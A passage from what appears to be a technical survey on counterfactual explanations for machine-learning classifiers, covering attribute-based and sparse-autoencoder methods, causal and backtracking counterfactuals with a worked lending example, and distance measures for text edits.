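All participants used the word "glasses" when describing the top coordinate for perceived age. *Diffusion Counterfactuals for Image Regressors* (2025) reports that a different kind of generator also often added glasses to make a young face look old to an age-estimation model. The paper then compared the model's estimates for original and edited photographs and concluded that the model had learned a spurious correlation.

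### DiVE and the explanations it leaves out

A smile classifier's nearest counterfactual usually adds or removes a smile. Rodríguez, Caccia and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Trivial Counterfactual Explanations with Diverse Valuable Explanations*, call such an explanation trivial because a developer learns nothing from it about the classifier's faults. Their method, DiVE, uses a VAE trained so that each latent coordinate tends to control a separate property. It searches for several counterfactuals at once and penalizes the pixel distance, the L1 size of the latent change, and similarity between the counterfactuals. The L1 penalty is meant to keep the number of changed attributes small. Two variants restrict which coordinates each counterfactual may change, so that some cannot change the most influential coordinates.

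To count the changes, Rodríguez and colleagues used a separate attribute detector, which they call an oracle. They classed a counterfactual as non-trivial if the explained classifier changed its label and the oracle did not. These are the results for a classifier of "young" faces:

| Method | Attributes changed, on average | Non-trivial |
|---|---|---|
| Progressive Exaggeration (a GAN) | 3.74 | 5.1% |
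| xGEM+ (a latent search without DiVE's penalties) | 6.92 | 18.6% |
| DiVE | 4.81 | 43.5% |
| DiVE with groups of coordinates kept apart | 4.58 | 51.1% |

The method with the fewest changes produced almost only trivial explanations. Whether that is a fault depends on the explanation's purpose. If a classifier predicts age from how old the face looks, the trivial explanation is the faithful one, and a search that avoids the most influential coordinates will miss it. DiVE is therefore better suited to finding additional weaknesses than to showing what a decision mainly depended on. The test for non-trivial explanations also can't exclude adversarial examples, since invisible noise would pass if it changed the classifier's prediction but not the oracle's label.

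Rodríguez and colleagues also explained a smile classifier trained on photographs in which the men smiled and the women didn't. DiVE detected the classifier's reliance on gender but greatly understated it. When DiVE altered faces so that the classifier labelled them as smiling, the apparent gender changed in 22% of cases, whereas Rodríguez and colleagues estimated the classifier's actual bias at 75%.

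### When attributes move together

In CelebA, blond hair correlates with being female and with heavy makeup. If a counterfactual for "blond" also adds makeup, there are at least three possible reasons. The classifier may use makeup as evidence, the generator may have learned to draw the two together, or the detector may infer makeup from the hair. The number of changed attributes is the same in each case.

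*Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Explanations* (2022), the paper that introduced DiME, argues that a low count can therefore mislead. Suppose one method reveals every spurious correlation that a classifier has learned, and another can edit only the main feature. The less informative method gets the better count. The paper proposes a measure called Correlation Difference:

$$\mathrm{CD} = \sum_a \big|\,c_{qa} - c^{M}_{qa}\,\big|$$

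Here $c_{qa}$ is the correlation between the target attribute $q$ and another attribute $a$ in the data's labels, and $c^{M}_{qa}$ is the correlation between the changes that method $M$ makes to them. A lower Correlation Difference is better. When the target attribute was smiling, DiME changed 3.72 attributes on average and DiVE changed 4.63, but their Correlation Differences were nearly equal, at 2.30 and 2.36.

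Correlation Difference corrects the count of changed attributes by judging the changes against correlations in the data. If a classifier recognizes blond hair from the hair alone, a counterfactual faithful to it changes only the hair. Correlation Difference would penalize that counterfactual for leaving the makeup unchanged, because makeup and blond hair are correlated in the data. The measure therefore rewards faithfulness to the classifier only if the classifier has learned all of the data's correlations.

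The detector, or oracle, is another source of error. Rodríguez and colleagues chose an oracle pretrained to recognize faces on a much larger dataset because they considered it less likely to share the classifier's biases, and its outputs correlated significantly with human judgements. But the DiME paper fine-tuned such an oracle on CelebA, whose labels contain the same correlations. If the oracle has learned to treat blond hair as evidence of makeup, it may count a change of hair colour as two changes.

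Holding every other attribute fixed isn't always possible either. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) warns that a language model may still infer a person's race from their name after the mention of race is deleted from a text. The method in *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues, 2026) lets users switch named concepts on and off while respecting correlations between features. The causal relations among attributes determine which ones should change together, and a count of changed attributes leaves those relations out.

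### DeX: removing a concept without drawing the result

Baia and Cavallaro (2025), in *Cross-modal Counterfactual Explanations*, avoid the generator altogether. They explain a classifier that decides whether a photograph is private or public. It is a linear classifier on top of OmniBind, a model that maps images and text into the same space, so that a photograph of a car lies near the word "car". Their method, DeX, has five steps:

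1. One model describes the photograph in words, and another extracts tags such as "woman" and "driver's license".
2. DeX lists every combination of up to three tags.
3. For each combination, it takes the embedding of a text prompt that names the tags, subtracts the embedding of a neutral prompt such as "a photo of object", and scales the difference to length 1.
4. It subtracts the resulting direction from the photograph's embedding and runs the classifier.
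5. Among the combinations that change "private" to "public", it favours those with high confidence and a small change in the embedding, and reports up to three that differ from one another.

An explanation might be that the photograph would have been public without "license, woman, issuing agency".

Baia and Cavallaro compared DeX with CounTEX, which adjusts the weights of a fixed list of concepts, on two collections of photographs. DeX found a valid counterfactual for 99.4% of the correctly classified private images in PrivacyAlert and 92% of those in VISPR. CounTEX reached 100% on both but often changed more than 50 concepts. Between 75% and 77% of DeX's tags described something an independent tagger also found in the photograph, compared with 35% and 15% for CounTEX's top three concepts.

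The three-tag limit keeps DeX's explanations short, since every edit moves the embedding by a straight-line distance of exactly 1, whatever the concept. Baia and Cavallaro instead measure closeness by the angle between the old and new embeddings. If image embeddings also have length 1, removing a concept that matches the photograph well changes the angle more than removing one that barely matches it, so this measure favours removing concepts that barely match.

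Another of their tests raises a doubt about validity. They added random noise to each embedding instead of a concept. At least one of 200 random attempts flipped the label for 22% of the images in PrivacyAlert and 46% of those in VISPR. DeX also makes many attempts, since ten tags give 175 combinations. Requiring a confidence of at least 0.7 in the new label reduced these figures to 3% and 26%, while DeX's validity stayed high. This threshold works well for PrivacyAlert, but for VISPR a confident flip is still only moderate evidence that the named concept mattered.

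### The watermark that is not on the list

Suppose the watermark classifier reduces each photograph to a watermark signal between 0 and 1, and outputs "smiling" when the signal is at least 0.5. A developer wants to explain its output for a photograph of a serious face without a watermark, where the signal is 0. The developer's list of attributes contains "smiling" and "outdoors" but not "watermark".

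The developer finds the direction for an attribute by taking the average signal over photographs that have it and subtracting the average over those that don't. Watermarks appear on 95% of the smiling faces and 5% of the serious ones, so one unit of "smiling" raises the signal by 0.9. They appear on 60% of the outdoor photographs and 40% of the others, so one unit of "outdoors" raises it by 0.2.

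| Attribute added | Rise in the signal per unit | Units needed to flip the output |
|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 0.9 | 0.56 |
| Outdoors | 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Watermark, if it were on the list | 1 | 0.5 |

The nearest change on the developer's list that flips the classifier's output is to "smiling". The resulting explanation is that the classifier would have output "smiling" if the person had been smiling. This explanation names only one attribute, and it is valid because editing that attribute's number does change the output. But it makes the classifier look sound, although a real smile would have had no effect. Adding "watermark" to the list only partly solves the problem. The two explanations tie if we count the attributes changed, but the correct one is closer if we measure the size of the change, with a distance of 0.5 compared with 0.56.

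The same mistake can occur when a generator draws smiles and watermarks together, if the detector has no attribute for watermarks. In either case, the developer could expose the mistake by running the classifier on a smiling face without a watermark.

Abid and colleagues tested CCE after deleting each planted concept from its list. For the network that had seen dogs only in snow, the top five concepts were then mountain, car, dog, minibike and headlight. For dogs on beds, they were sofa, dog, bedclothes, muzzle and headboard. For cats with mirrors, the top two were "inside arm" and "headlight". Abid and colleagues say such answers hint at the missing concept. That is fair for beds, but a developer who reads "car" and "headlight" is unlikely to think of snow. When CCE explained a classifier of skin diseases, it sometimes returned "water" or "ashcan", perhaps because their directions resemble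 those of skin textures missing from the list.

DeX builds a new list of tags for each photograph but can still omit an important one. One photograph showed six people around a table, and its description mentioned them, but the extracted tags were dining table, chairs, cups, bottle, backpacks, conversation and studies. Baia and Cavallaro suspect that the presence of people is enough to make an image private in this data, but an explanation built from those tags cannot include it.

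### Does the vocabulary cap faithfulness?

These cases suggest a general problem with drawing explanations from a fixed list of attributes. If the classifier relies on an attribute that isn't listed, the search must either fail or flip the output through a listed attribute that correlates with it. Failure would be more informative, but benchmarks reward validity, so designers have an incentive to build methods that return the correlated attribute. A better search cannot find an attribute that isn't on the list. *Neural Concept Verifier* (2025) similarly acknowledges that its formal guarantee of faithfulness holds only relative to the concepts it receives. *MCCE* (2024) notes that concept methods usually assume a complete list and proposes a correction for unobserved concepts, which may improve the estimated effects of the named concepts but doesn't identify the unobserved ones.

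One reply is to learn the attributes from the classifier. StylEx does this in part, and its results on retinal images show how much it can matter. *Towards Fine-Grained Interpretability* (Zhang, Yin and Lee, 2025) uses no attribute list. Its method starts with a misclassified image of a bird, finds the location in the classifier's feature map that contributes most to the prediction, and replaces the features there with similar ones from correctly classified images. It repeats this until the classifier gives the right label. The user sees which part of the bird mattered, but still has to guess whether it was the colour, the texture or the shape.

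*Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) learns concept directions from a network's own representation. In one example, the network labelled a photograph "driveway" with 69% confidence. Removing one concept left the label unchanged, but then adding another changed it to "runway" with 57% confidence. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) warns that concepts learned with the help of task labels become more useful for the task but less explainable to the reader. The classifier may still use a feature that is hard to name, however.

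### Sparse-autoencoder features as units of change

Another reply uses sparse autoencoders, which express a network's feature vector as a combination of a few directions chosen from thousands. Using only a few at a time encourages each direction to represent one recognizable attribute, and nobody has to choose the attributes in advance.

Bender and colleagues (2026) built counterfactuals from such directions with a method called DiDAE. They first fit a linear imitation of the classifier, using as few directions as possible, to find out which directions the classifier uses. For each of these directions, DiDAE moves an image's value to the highest or lowest found in real data. If this changes the imitation's label, a diffusion model renders the edited image. The flip counts as verified if the real classifier's label also changes and the direction's value in the new image has moved the intended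 way.

They applied this to a classifier that distinguishes freight cars from passenger cars, using a public set of 6,144 directions. The direction with the most verified flips changed the body of the car. Rail tracks came second, with 40 verified flips, and graffiti came third. Earlier work had reported the graffiti shortcut, but the tracks shortcut was new. After one round of retraining on counterfactuals for the tracks direction, accuracy averaged over cars with and without tracks rose from 96.4% to 97.2%.

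Verification made a large difference. For a fireboat classifier with a planted water-jet shortcut, the water-jet direction flipped the imitation's prediction 444 times, and 92 of these flips were verified. A direction automatically named "hertfordshire" flipped it 309 times, but only 4 of these flips were verified. Some of the loss may come from the imitation or the image generator, but the results are still a reason for caution about CCE and DeX, which stop at the edited feature vector and never check an image.

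The vocabulary problem still partly affects DiDAE. Its directions came from CLIP, a model that links images and text, while the freight-car classifier used features from a different network. If the classifier relied on something that none of the 6,144 directions captured, the imitation would have to use a substitute. The directions' names are also unreliable. The "tracks" direction turned out to mean a central view down a receding track, and many of its edits recomposed the whole scene. Verification confirms only that the intended value moved, so other things may also have changed.

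*SALVE* (2025) trains its sparse autoencoder on the activity of the classifier itself, which removes the dependence on another network. Tests on two types of network found features that match visible parts of images. But according to *Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations* (2026), large sparse autoencoders often give unstable results, with no standard match between features and concepts. The number of changed features can then depend on which autoencoder is used. To address this, *CASL* (2026) uses labelled concepts to align the features with human terms. *Concept-SAE* (2025) also names its features, and raising the scores for "beard" and "Adam's apple" inside a network corrected its predictions for men it had misclassified. Such names make the features easier to read, but someone again has to choose the list of concepts.

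A single direction may also capture only part of an attribute. Bender and colleagues tried to stop a hair-colour classifier from relying on gender by deleting the gender direction from its features. This removed 22.6% of its error on balanced test photographs, whereas retraining it on counterfactuals removed 70.6%. They explain that the underlying network spreads a concept over several redundant directions. An explanation that changes only one of these directions may therefore leave the classifier with much of the same information.

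## Distance in a causal model of the inputs

Counting changed attributes treats each of them as if it could change alone, but some attributes cause others. A pay rise usually leaves an applicant with more savings, whereas finding money in an old account doesn't raise anyone's salary. A structural causal model records such influences as a set of equations, one for each variable:

$$V_i := f_i(\mathrm{PA}_i, U_i)$$

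Here $\mathrm{PA}_i$ (the parents) are the direct causes of $V_i$ in the model, and $U_i$ is a background, or exogenous, variable that stands for everything else that affects $V_i$. The sign := means that the right side determines the left, not the reverse. Drawing an arrow from each cause to its effect gives the causal graph. If the arrows never form a loop, the background variables determine the values of all the other variables.

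### Savings that follow income

Suppose applicants save out of their salaries, so that income *a* and savings *b*, in units of £10,000, obey

$$a := u_a, \qquad b := a + u_b$$

The refused applicant has an income of 3 and savings of 2, so $u_a$ = 3 and $u_b$ = −1. The lender still accepts anyone for whom 2*a* + *b* is at least 10, and this applicant scores 8.

An interventional counterfactual overrides the equation of the variable that changes and keeps the background variables as they were. von Kügelgen and colleagues describe the standard procedure, which has three steps:

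1. Abduction: infer the background variables from the observed facts. Here they are 3 and −1.
2. Action: replace the equation for income with the new income.
3. Prediction: solve the remaining equations. Savings become the new income minus 1.

If savings follow income, the score is 2*a* + (*a* − 1), which reaches 10 when *a* is 3.67. Raising income by £6,667 is therefore enough, and savings rise by the same amount.

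A backtracking counterfactual keeps every equation and changes the background variables, preferably only slightly. In terms of those variables, the score is $3u_a + u_b$, so gaining the two missing points requires $3\delta_a + \delta_b = 2$. The smallest change under squared distance is $\delta_a = 0.6$ and $\delta_b = 0.2$. Income becomes £36,000 and savings become £28,000. Of the extra £8,000 in savings, £6,000 comes from the higher income and £2,000 from the applicant having been slightly thriftier.

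| Counterfactual | Income | Savings | What differs from the actual case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest input under plain L1 | £40,000 | £20,000 | Income only, with savings held fixed |
| Interventional | £36,667 | £26,667 | The equation for income |
| Backtracking | £36,000 | £28,000 | Both background variables |

All three score exactly 10. The first does not account for the causal model, since under these equations an applicant who earned £10,000 more would also have saved more.

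The two causal readings differ more sharply when the supposition concerns an effect. Suppose the applicant had savings of £40,000. Under an intervention, their income stays at £30,000, because savings don't influence income. Backtracking attributes the larger savings to changes in the background variables. With squared distance, it divides the change equally between the two variables, which raises income to £40,000 too. von Kügelgen and colleagues cite experiments by Gerstenberg and others in which people were more likely to backtrack when thinking about the causes of an imagined state than about its effects.

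Backtracking can also start from the decision itself, as in "had we accepted you", and work back to the inputs.

### The distance moves to the background variables

Backtracking needs a way to choose among the many background values that would give the required result. von Kügelgen and colleagues use a probability distribution over alternative background values $u^*$, given the actual values $u$. One way to build it is from a distance:

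$$P_B(u^* \mid u) \propto e^{-d(u^*,u)}$$

They suggest that the actual values should always be the most likely, which corresponds to centering in the philosophers' rankings of worlds. They also allow mixtures in which common background values count as closer than rare ones.

The choice of scale matters for this distance too. If $u_b$ varies four times as much as $u_a$ across applicants, and we divide each change by its variable's standard deviation before squaring, the lender's counterfactual becomes an income of £32,400 and savings of £35,200. With an unscaled L1 distance, only $u_a$ changes, because a unit of it adds three points to the score and a unit of $u_b$ adds one, so the result is the interventional counterfactual. The equations alone give no reason to prefer any of these answers.

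Kladny, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Backtracking Counterfactuals for Causally Compliant Explanations*, made the method practical for images. They learn each equation with a generative network that can run backwards, at least approximately. If $F$ is the function that turns background variables into observed ones, the method solves

$$\arg\min_{x'} \sum_i d_i\big(F_i^{-1}(x'),\, F_i^{-1}(x)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad x'_S = x^*_S$$

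where $x^*_S$ holds the values that the user wants to suppose. If the causal model contains only an image and a classifier's prediction from it, the objective reduces to a search in the latent space of an ordinary generator. The latent search of Dombrowski and colleagues is therefore a backtracking method whose causal model treats the whole image as one variable.

Fatemi, Sharifian and Yassaee (2025), in *A New Approach to Backtracking Counterfactual Explanations*, object that a counterfactual can be close in its background variables and still look quite unlike the original input. Their method, BRACE, adds the two distances together:

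$$\arg\min_{x'}\; d_X(x,x') + \lambda\, d_U\big(F^{-1}(x),\,F^{-1}(x')\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad h(x') = y'$$

Here $h$ is the classifier and $y'$ is the desired output. Setting $\lambda$ to 0 gives the search of Wachter and colleagues, and as $\lambda$ grows without bound, the result approaches deep backtracking. Fatemi and colleagues use L1 for the observed features and L2 for the background variables. For the lender, any $\lambda$ up to about 0.35 gives the plain L1 answer, in which only income changes. At $\lambda$ = 1 the answer happens to be exactly the interventional one, and for very large $\lambda$ it approaches £36,000 and £28,000. Changing $\lambda$ therefore moves the explanation through all three rows of the table, and the lender's rule does not determine which value to use.

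One test of the method used a logistic regression trained on German credit records. In the causal graph, gender and age affect the size of the loan, which affects the repayment period. The model classified a 24-year-old woman as high-risk. The last column below shows the loan divided by the repayment period in months.

| Method | Age | Loan | Months | Payment per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original application | 24 | $4,308 | 48 | $90 |
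| Wachter and colleagues | 24 | $4,308 | 32.8 | $131 |
| Causal recourse (interventions) | 24 | $4,308 | 32.8 | $131 |
| BRACE, λ = 1 | 24 | $4,087 | 33.0 | $124 |
| BRACE, λ = 1.2 | 24 | $3,736 | 33.3 | $112 |
| Deep backtracking | 27.2 | $2,727 | 35.7 | $76 |

The second and third rows agree because the repayment period does not affect the other features, so intervening on it is the same as changing it alone. Fatemi and colleagues argue that their explanations are more useful because the monthly payment stays closer to the original $90. By that standard, deep backtracking does even better, since its payment is 15% below the original, while BRACE's at $\lambda$ = 1.2 is 25% above it. However, deep backtracking would require the woman to be three years older. Someone who wants to know how the classifier works learns most from the plain counterfactual, which shows that a shorter repayment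 period was enough by itself.

### Equations and closest worlds

Judea Pearl, who developed this framework, meant interventions to replace Lewis's small miracles with something more exact. The two approaches agree in a wide range of cases. In 1998 Galles and Pearl gave axioms for counterfactuals computed from structural equations, and *Benchmarking Counterfactual Image Generation* (Melistas, Spyrou and colleagues, 2024) restates two of them. Effectiveness means that a variable forced to a value takes that value. Composition means that forcing a variable to the value it would have had anyway changes nothing else. Composition is much like centering, because both ensure that supposing something already true leaves the actual facts in place.

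Halpern and Pass (2025), in *Causality Without Causal Models*, restate an earlier theorem of Halpern's that connects causal models to closeness between worlds. The theorem applies to a causal model without loops and a ranking of worlds in which the closest worlds obey the model's equations and keep its background variables unless the antecedent changes them. The model and the ranking agree on every counterfactual whose antecedent sets particular variables to particular values.

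The agreement can fail for looser antecedents, such as "if your income had not been £30,000". Halpern and Pass extend causal models to such sentences by counting them as true if at least one permitted value gives the stated result. Since some other incomes lead to acceptance and some to refusal, "we would have accepted you" and "we would have refused you" are then both true, which is impossible under any ranking of worlds.

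The search for a counterfactual explanation starts from an equally loose antecedent, "if your income and savings had been such that we accepted you". The causal model's equations determine what follows from each particular income, but choosing an income still requires a distance or a cost.

In the same framework, a ranking of worlds can obey all the equations and still backtrack if the closest worlds need not keep the background variables at their actual values. Halpern and Pass use Lewis's example in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, and Billy's would have done so a moment later. If neither of them throws in the closest world where Billy doesn't throw, the bottle survives in that world, and Billy's throw counts as a cause of the shattering. Most people would say that it wasn't a cause, since his rock never touched the intact bottle.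 Backtracking can similarly make savings count as a cause of a lender's decision when the lender ignores them.

### Why advice needs the causal model

Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera make the case for causal distance in *Algorithmic Recourse* (2020). They argue that actions read straight off a nearest counterfactual can cost more than necessary or fail altogether. Instead of the smallest shift in the features, they look for the cheapest set of interventions $A$:

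$$\min_{A}\; \mathrm{cost}(A;x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad h(x') = \text{accept}, \quad x' = F_A\big(F^{-1}(x)\big)$$

$F^{-1}$ recovers the background variables, and $F_A$ solves the equations after the interventions. *Equality of Effort via Algorithmic Recourse* (2022) uses this method to measure the effort each person needs to reach an outcome, and gives the result for each feature. A feature that the person acts on changes by the chosen amount. Any other feature depends on the old and new values of its causes, so savings become 2 + (3.67 − 3) = 2.67 without any separate effort.

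For the lender's applicant, the plain L1 explanation gives a required income rise of £10,000, which is 50% more than they need. The causal counterfactual is farther from the original form, at an L1 distance of 1.33 compared with 1, but it requires a smaller action because the applicant only has to raise their income. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) makes the general point that the smallest intervention need not produce the nearest counterfactual. The plain explanation can also understate the required rise, as it did when the extra income required a course paid for out of savings.

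These are good reasons to use a causal model for advice, but the assumptions are demanding. The method requires the complete set of equations, each equation must be invertible, and the features must have no hidden common causes. It must also search over subsets of features to act on, and each additional feature doubles the number of subsets. Fatemi and colleagues' method avoids that search but still requires the equations.

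### Two causal models

A lender that explains its decision with the causal counterfactual is using two causal models at once. In the world, income raises savings. Inside the classifier, income and savings are separate inputs with weights of 2 and 1, and neither affects the other. The causal answer gives a unit of income an effect of 3 on the score:

$$3 = 2 + 1 \times 1$$

The 2 is the classifier's weight on income. The product is the classifier's weight on savings multiplied by the effect of income on savings, and that effect comes from the applicant's circumstances rather than the classifier.

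The figure of 3 is wrong if the question is what the classifier computes. Entering an income of £36,667 and the actual savings of £20,000 on the form gives a score of 9.33, and the lender refuses. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing et al., 2019) gives the principle behind this check. It separates a person's true features from the numbers entered into the algorithm. Only the numbers cause the output, and one can set them independently, whatever the causal relations among the true features. The paper supports the version of feature attribution that is true to the model, but the same distinction applies to counterfactuals.

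Two further cases show how badly the causal answer can describe a classifier. Consider another lender that ignores savings and accepts anyone who earns at least £36,667. The smallest intervention for this applicant and the resulting counterfactual are the same as before, with savings up by £6,667. The explanation is therefore the same whether or not the lender uses savings. Now suppose the first lender's rule stays the same, but rents go up and applicants save only half of any extra income. Each unit of income then adds 2.5 points, so the required rise becomes £8,000 and the explanation changes even though the classifier hasn't.

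The objection no longer applies if the question is what would have happened to the applicant. With a pay rise of £6,667, this person would have had more savings by the time they applied, and the lender would have accepted them. They did not need an income of £40,000, even though a form with that income and the old savings is the nearest one the lender accepts under L1. von Kügelgen and colleagues agree that advice must take such consequences into account. *Causal Shapley Values* goes further and does not separate features in the world from inputs to the model, on the grounds that real causal relations make an explanation better.

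The strongest examples in favor of causal distance involve features that the classifier doesn't receive. Halpern and Pass discuss a case in which gender affects salary, and salary affects a loan decision. If the classifier receives only the salary, changing its inputs one by one will never reveal any effect of gender. The causal model does reveal it. Someone challenging the lender may reasonably care about that effect, and about whether it runs through salary or through a less acceptable route, such as prejudiced beliefs about who repays. But the size of the effect depends on how employers pay men and women as well as on the classifier.

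von Kügelgen and colleagues propose backtracking for people who want to understand or contest a decision, partly because it keeps counterfactuals near the data. That advantage comes at the cost already seen with latent distances: for the lender that ignores savings, backtracking also raises savings by £6,667.

A lender can answer both questions by reporting the two parts separately. Its rule gives 2 points for each £10,000 of income, and an applicant who saves the extra money gains another point. An applicant who would have sent the money to relatives can then reject the second part without disputing the first. The combined figure of 3 doesn't show that one of the points depends on saving the money.

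### Causal counterfactuals of images

The distinction is even sharper for images, because the causal arrow between image and label can point either way. A tumour causes the bright patch on a brain scan, and the patch causes a classifier to output "tumour". Kladny and colleagues point out that their method is meant to explain the true variable, whereas counterfactual explanations in the style of Wachter and colleagues explain the prediction.

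In a deep structural causal model, neural networks learn the equations. A standard test case is Morpho-MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which stroke thickness affects brightness, and both affect the image. To make a digit thicker, the method infers one background variable for the brightness and another for the image, sets the new thickness, recomputes the brightness, and generates the image from the new values.

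Kladny and colleagues compared the two causal readings on these digits. When they set the thickness, both gave the same result, because thickness has no causes in the model. When they set the brightness, the intervention left the thickness unchanged and produced thin, bright digits unlike any in the data, while backtracking also made the digits thicker. They regard the interventional result as a weakness for showing how the data arise, but it may be an advantage for explaining a classifier, since a thin, bright digit can show which of the two properties the classifier responds to.

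An experiment on celebrity photographs used a causal graph in which age and gender affect both beards and baldness. When asked for a bearded version of an elderly woman, a backtracking method that changed few background variables switched the gender and left the age alone. Baldness also increased, because the causal equations make it more likely in old men. A method that counted changes in the attributes themselves switched the gender too, but left the baldness as it was. Backtracking follows the assumed causes of baldness more closely, but neither picture shows how a beard detector works.

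Melistas and colleagues compared three kinds of generator for interventional image counterfactuals: a VAE, a hierarchical VAE with several layers of latent variables, and a GAN. They used four criteria, the first two of which come from the axioms of Galles and Pearl:

- Composition: if nobody intervenes, the method should return the original image, even after ten repetitions.
- Effectiveness: separate predictors should find the intended attributes in the new image.
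- Realism: the new images should resemble real ones as a group.
- Minimality: the new image should differ from the original only as far as the intervention requires.

The hierarchical VAE did best on most measures. After an intervention on the digit in Morpho-MNIST, a predictor classified 97% of the hierarchical VAE's images as the intended digit, compared with 78% for the VAE and 45% for the GAN. Photographs were harder, and even the best generator reached an F1 score (a measure of classification accuracy with a maximum of 1) of only 0.44 after an intervention on the beard. With the larger graph of facial attributes, the GAN made the most realistic faces but did not preserve the person's identity or the background.

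Minimality is the criterion closest to the subject of distance. Melistas and colleagues measure it with a weighted form of the counterfactual latent divergence, which Sanchez and Tsaftaris (2022), in *Diffusion Causal Models for Counterfactual Estimation*, introduced because pixel distance can be large when the intended change alters the structure of an image and leaves everything else intact. They encode both images with a VAE and measure the divergence $D$ between the two codes. They then compare $D$ with the divergences between the original and real images, where $S_{\text{target}}$ contains those for images of the target class and $S_{\text{orig}}$ those for images of the original class:

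$$\mathrm{CLD} = \log\Big(e^{P(S_{\text{target}} \le D)} + e^{P(S_{\text{orig}} \ge D)}\Big)$$

Lower scores are better. The first probability is high if the counterfactual is farther from the original than most real images of the target class are. The second is high if the counterfactual is closer to the original than most images of the original's class are. The score therefore favours an intermediate distance over the smallest possible change. It ranges from 0.69 to 1.69, and an unchanged image gets 1.31.

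On handwritten digits, Sanchez and Tsaftaris's diffusion method scored 1.08, compared with 1.19 and 1.25 for two earlier methods. Sanchez and Tsaftaris had used the score to tune the strength of their method's edits, which gave it an advantage. In the later benchmark, the three generators had nearly the same weighted scores on brain scans (0.347 to 0.353), although the worst reproduced the original scans with seven times the pixel error of the best.

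None of the four criteria mentions a classifier to be explained, and Melistas and colleagues state that explaining classifiers is a different task. Sanchez and Tsaftaris acknowledge a limitation that shows the difference most clearly. Their method uses a classifier's gradient to push an image towards the new class. If a third variable influences both the class and the image, the classifier may rely on it, and the edit will then change the wrong thing. With the watermark classifier, the method might add a watermark to make a face "smile". The result would be wrong as a picture of the same person smiling but right as an explanation of the classifier.

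### When the graph is wrong

The examples so far assumed that the arrows in the causal model were correct. Suppose that income and the background variable for savings are independent and have equal variance across applicants, and that an analyst wrongly draws the arrow from savings to income. The analyst will estimate from the data that each extra pound of savings raises income by 50p. In this model, saving £10,000 more adds two points to the score, one directly and one through income, so it appears to be enough for approval. An applicant who follows this advice will have savings of £30,000 and an unchanged income of £30,000. They will score 9, and the lender will refuse them again.

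Backtracking is less sensitive to this mistake if we scale each background variable by its standard deviation and use squared distance. The reversed model then gives an income of £36,000 and savings of £28,000, exactly as the correct one does. In a linear model with independent background variables, this distance depends only on how the features vary together, so the causal graph does not affect the answer. The distance is the same as the latent distance of a linear generator. Under L1 distance on the same scaled variables, however, the correct model gives an income of £36,667 and savings of £26,667, while the reversed one gives £35,000 and £30,000.

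Kladny and colleagues found a similar dependence on the distance when they reversed the arrow between thickness and brightness and retrained the model. The search could then reach the new thickness by changing the brightness first, so the resulting brightness varied with the distance. With the correct graph, setting the thickness led to the same brightness under every distance they tried. They suspect that a search in an ordinary latent space can respect causal relations under special conditions, but their results show that it does not do so reliably in general.

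Fatemi and colleagues tested a milder error by adding random noise to the coefficients of their credit model. In three trials for the same woman, the recommended loan ranged from $3,572 to $3,839, the repayment period stayed near 33 months, and her age never changed. This is reassuring about imprecise coefficients, but all three trials used a causal graph whose arrows were assumed to be correct.

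Data alone often can't show that an arrow in a causal graph is wrong. Von Kügelgen and colleagues prove that two causal models give identical backtracking counterfactuals whenever the same background values lead to the same observed values in both. Their example has three such models. In the first, *X* copies a background variable and *Y* copies *X*; in the second, *Y* copies the background variable and *X* copies *Y*; in the third, both copy it directly. Backtracking gives the same answers in all three, while interventions on *X* change *Y* only in the first. A lender that gives advice has to use other evidence to choose between such models, such as what happened to earlier applicants after a pay rise. It doesn't need a causal graph of the applicant's life to explain its own rule, because it can change either box on the form and run the classifier again.

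## Closeness between texts and the explanation of language models

A lender can change one field on a form and run its classifier again, but language models usually take free text, which isn't divided into fields. A small edit to a text can change its meaning more than a large one. Inserting "never" before "failed to engage the audience" turns a complaint into praise, while a paraphrase can replace every word and keep the meaning. A search for counterfactuals also can't change a word by a hundredth, as it can a pixel or an income, so it has to try replacing whole words.

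### One film review, three distances

Token edit distance, or Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into another. The tokens may be words or the fragments of words that a language model reads. Embedding distance relies on an encoder that turns each text $x$ into a list of numbers $e(x)$, and compares the directions of the two lists:

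$$d(x,x') = 1 - \frac{e(x)\cdot e(x')}{\|e(x)\|\,\|e(x')\|}$$

The fraction is the cosine similarity, so the distance is 0 when the vectors point in the same direction. Concept-level change applies the attribute distance to text by counting the named properties that differ, regardless of wording.

One prompt from Kalyvas and colleagues contains the review "The movie was dull, predictable, and failed to engage the audience." The review criticizes the film's pace, originality and hold on viewers. Here are four ways to rewrite it.

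| Rewritten review | Words edited | Complaints changed |
|---|---|---|
| The movie was dull, predictable, and never failed to engage the audience. | 1 | 1 |
| The movie was engaging, enjoyable, and managed to engage the audience. | 3 | 3 |
| The movie was engaging, enjoyable, and pleasantly surprising. | 7 | 3 |
| Viewers sat bored through a tedious film that held no surprises. | 11 | 0 |

The paraphrase is farthest from the original by edit distance, but at distance zero by concept-level change. A good encoder should also place the paraphrase close to the original, but encoders tend to place a reversed verdict close to it too, because opposite verdicts on one film share their subject and most of their words. When the largest LLaMA model in the study by Kalyvas and colleagues edited film reviews to reverse its own verdict, it succeeded in 82% to 96% of cases, depending on the prompt, yet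 the average cosine similarity between the original and edited reviews was 0.97 to 0.98.

The distance that reveals the mechanism depends on the model. Suppose a classifier calls a review negative whenever it contains the word "dull". Under edit distance, the smallest change that flips the output replaces that word, so the explanation identifies the actual cause. A paraphrase that omits the word also flips the output, although the review makes the same complaints. A method that edits concepts would change the review to praise the film's pace, which flips the output but leads the reader to think that the classifier judges pace. For a model that does weigh the whole review, edit distance has the same weakness as pixel distance, because the shortest edit may exploit an odd reaction to a single word.

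### From minimal edits to single concepts

Early methods looked for short edits. Ross, Marasović and Peters (2020), in *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)*, trained a second language model, the editor, to fill gaps in a text so that it fits a given label. MiCE then works in rounds:

1. Use the classifier's gradients to find the words that most affect its prediction, and blank some of them out.
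2. Give the editor the gapped text and the target label, and collect 15 ways of filling the gaps.
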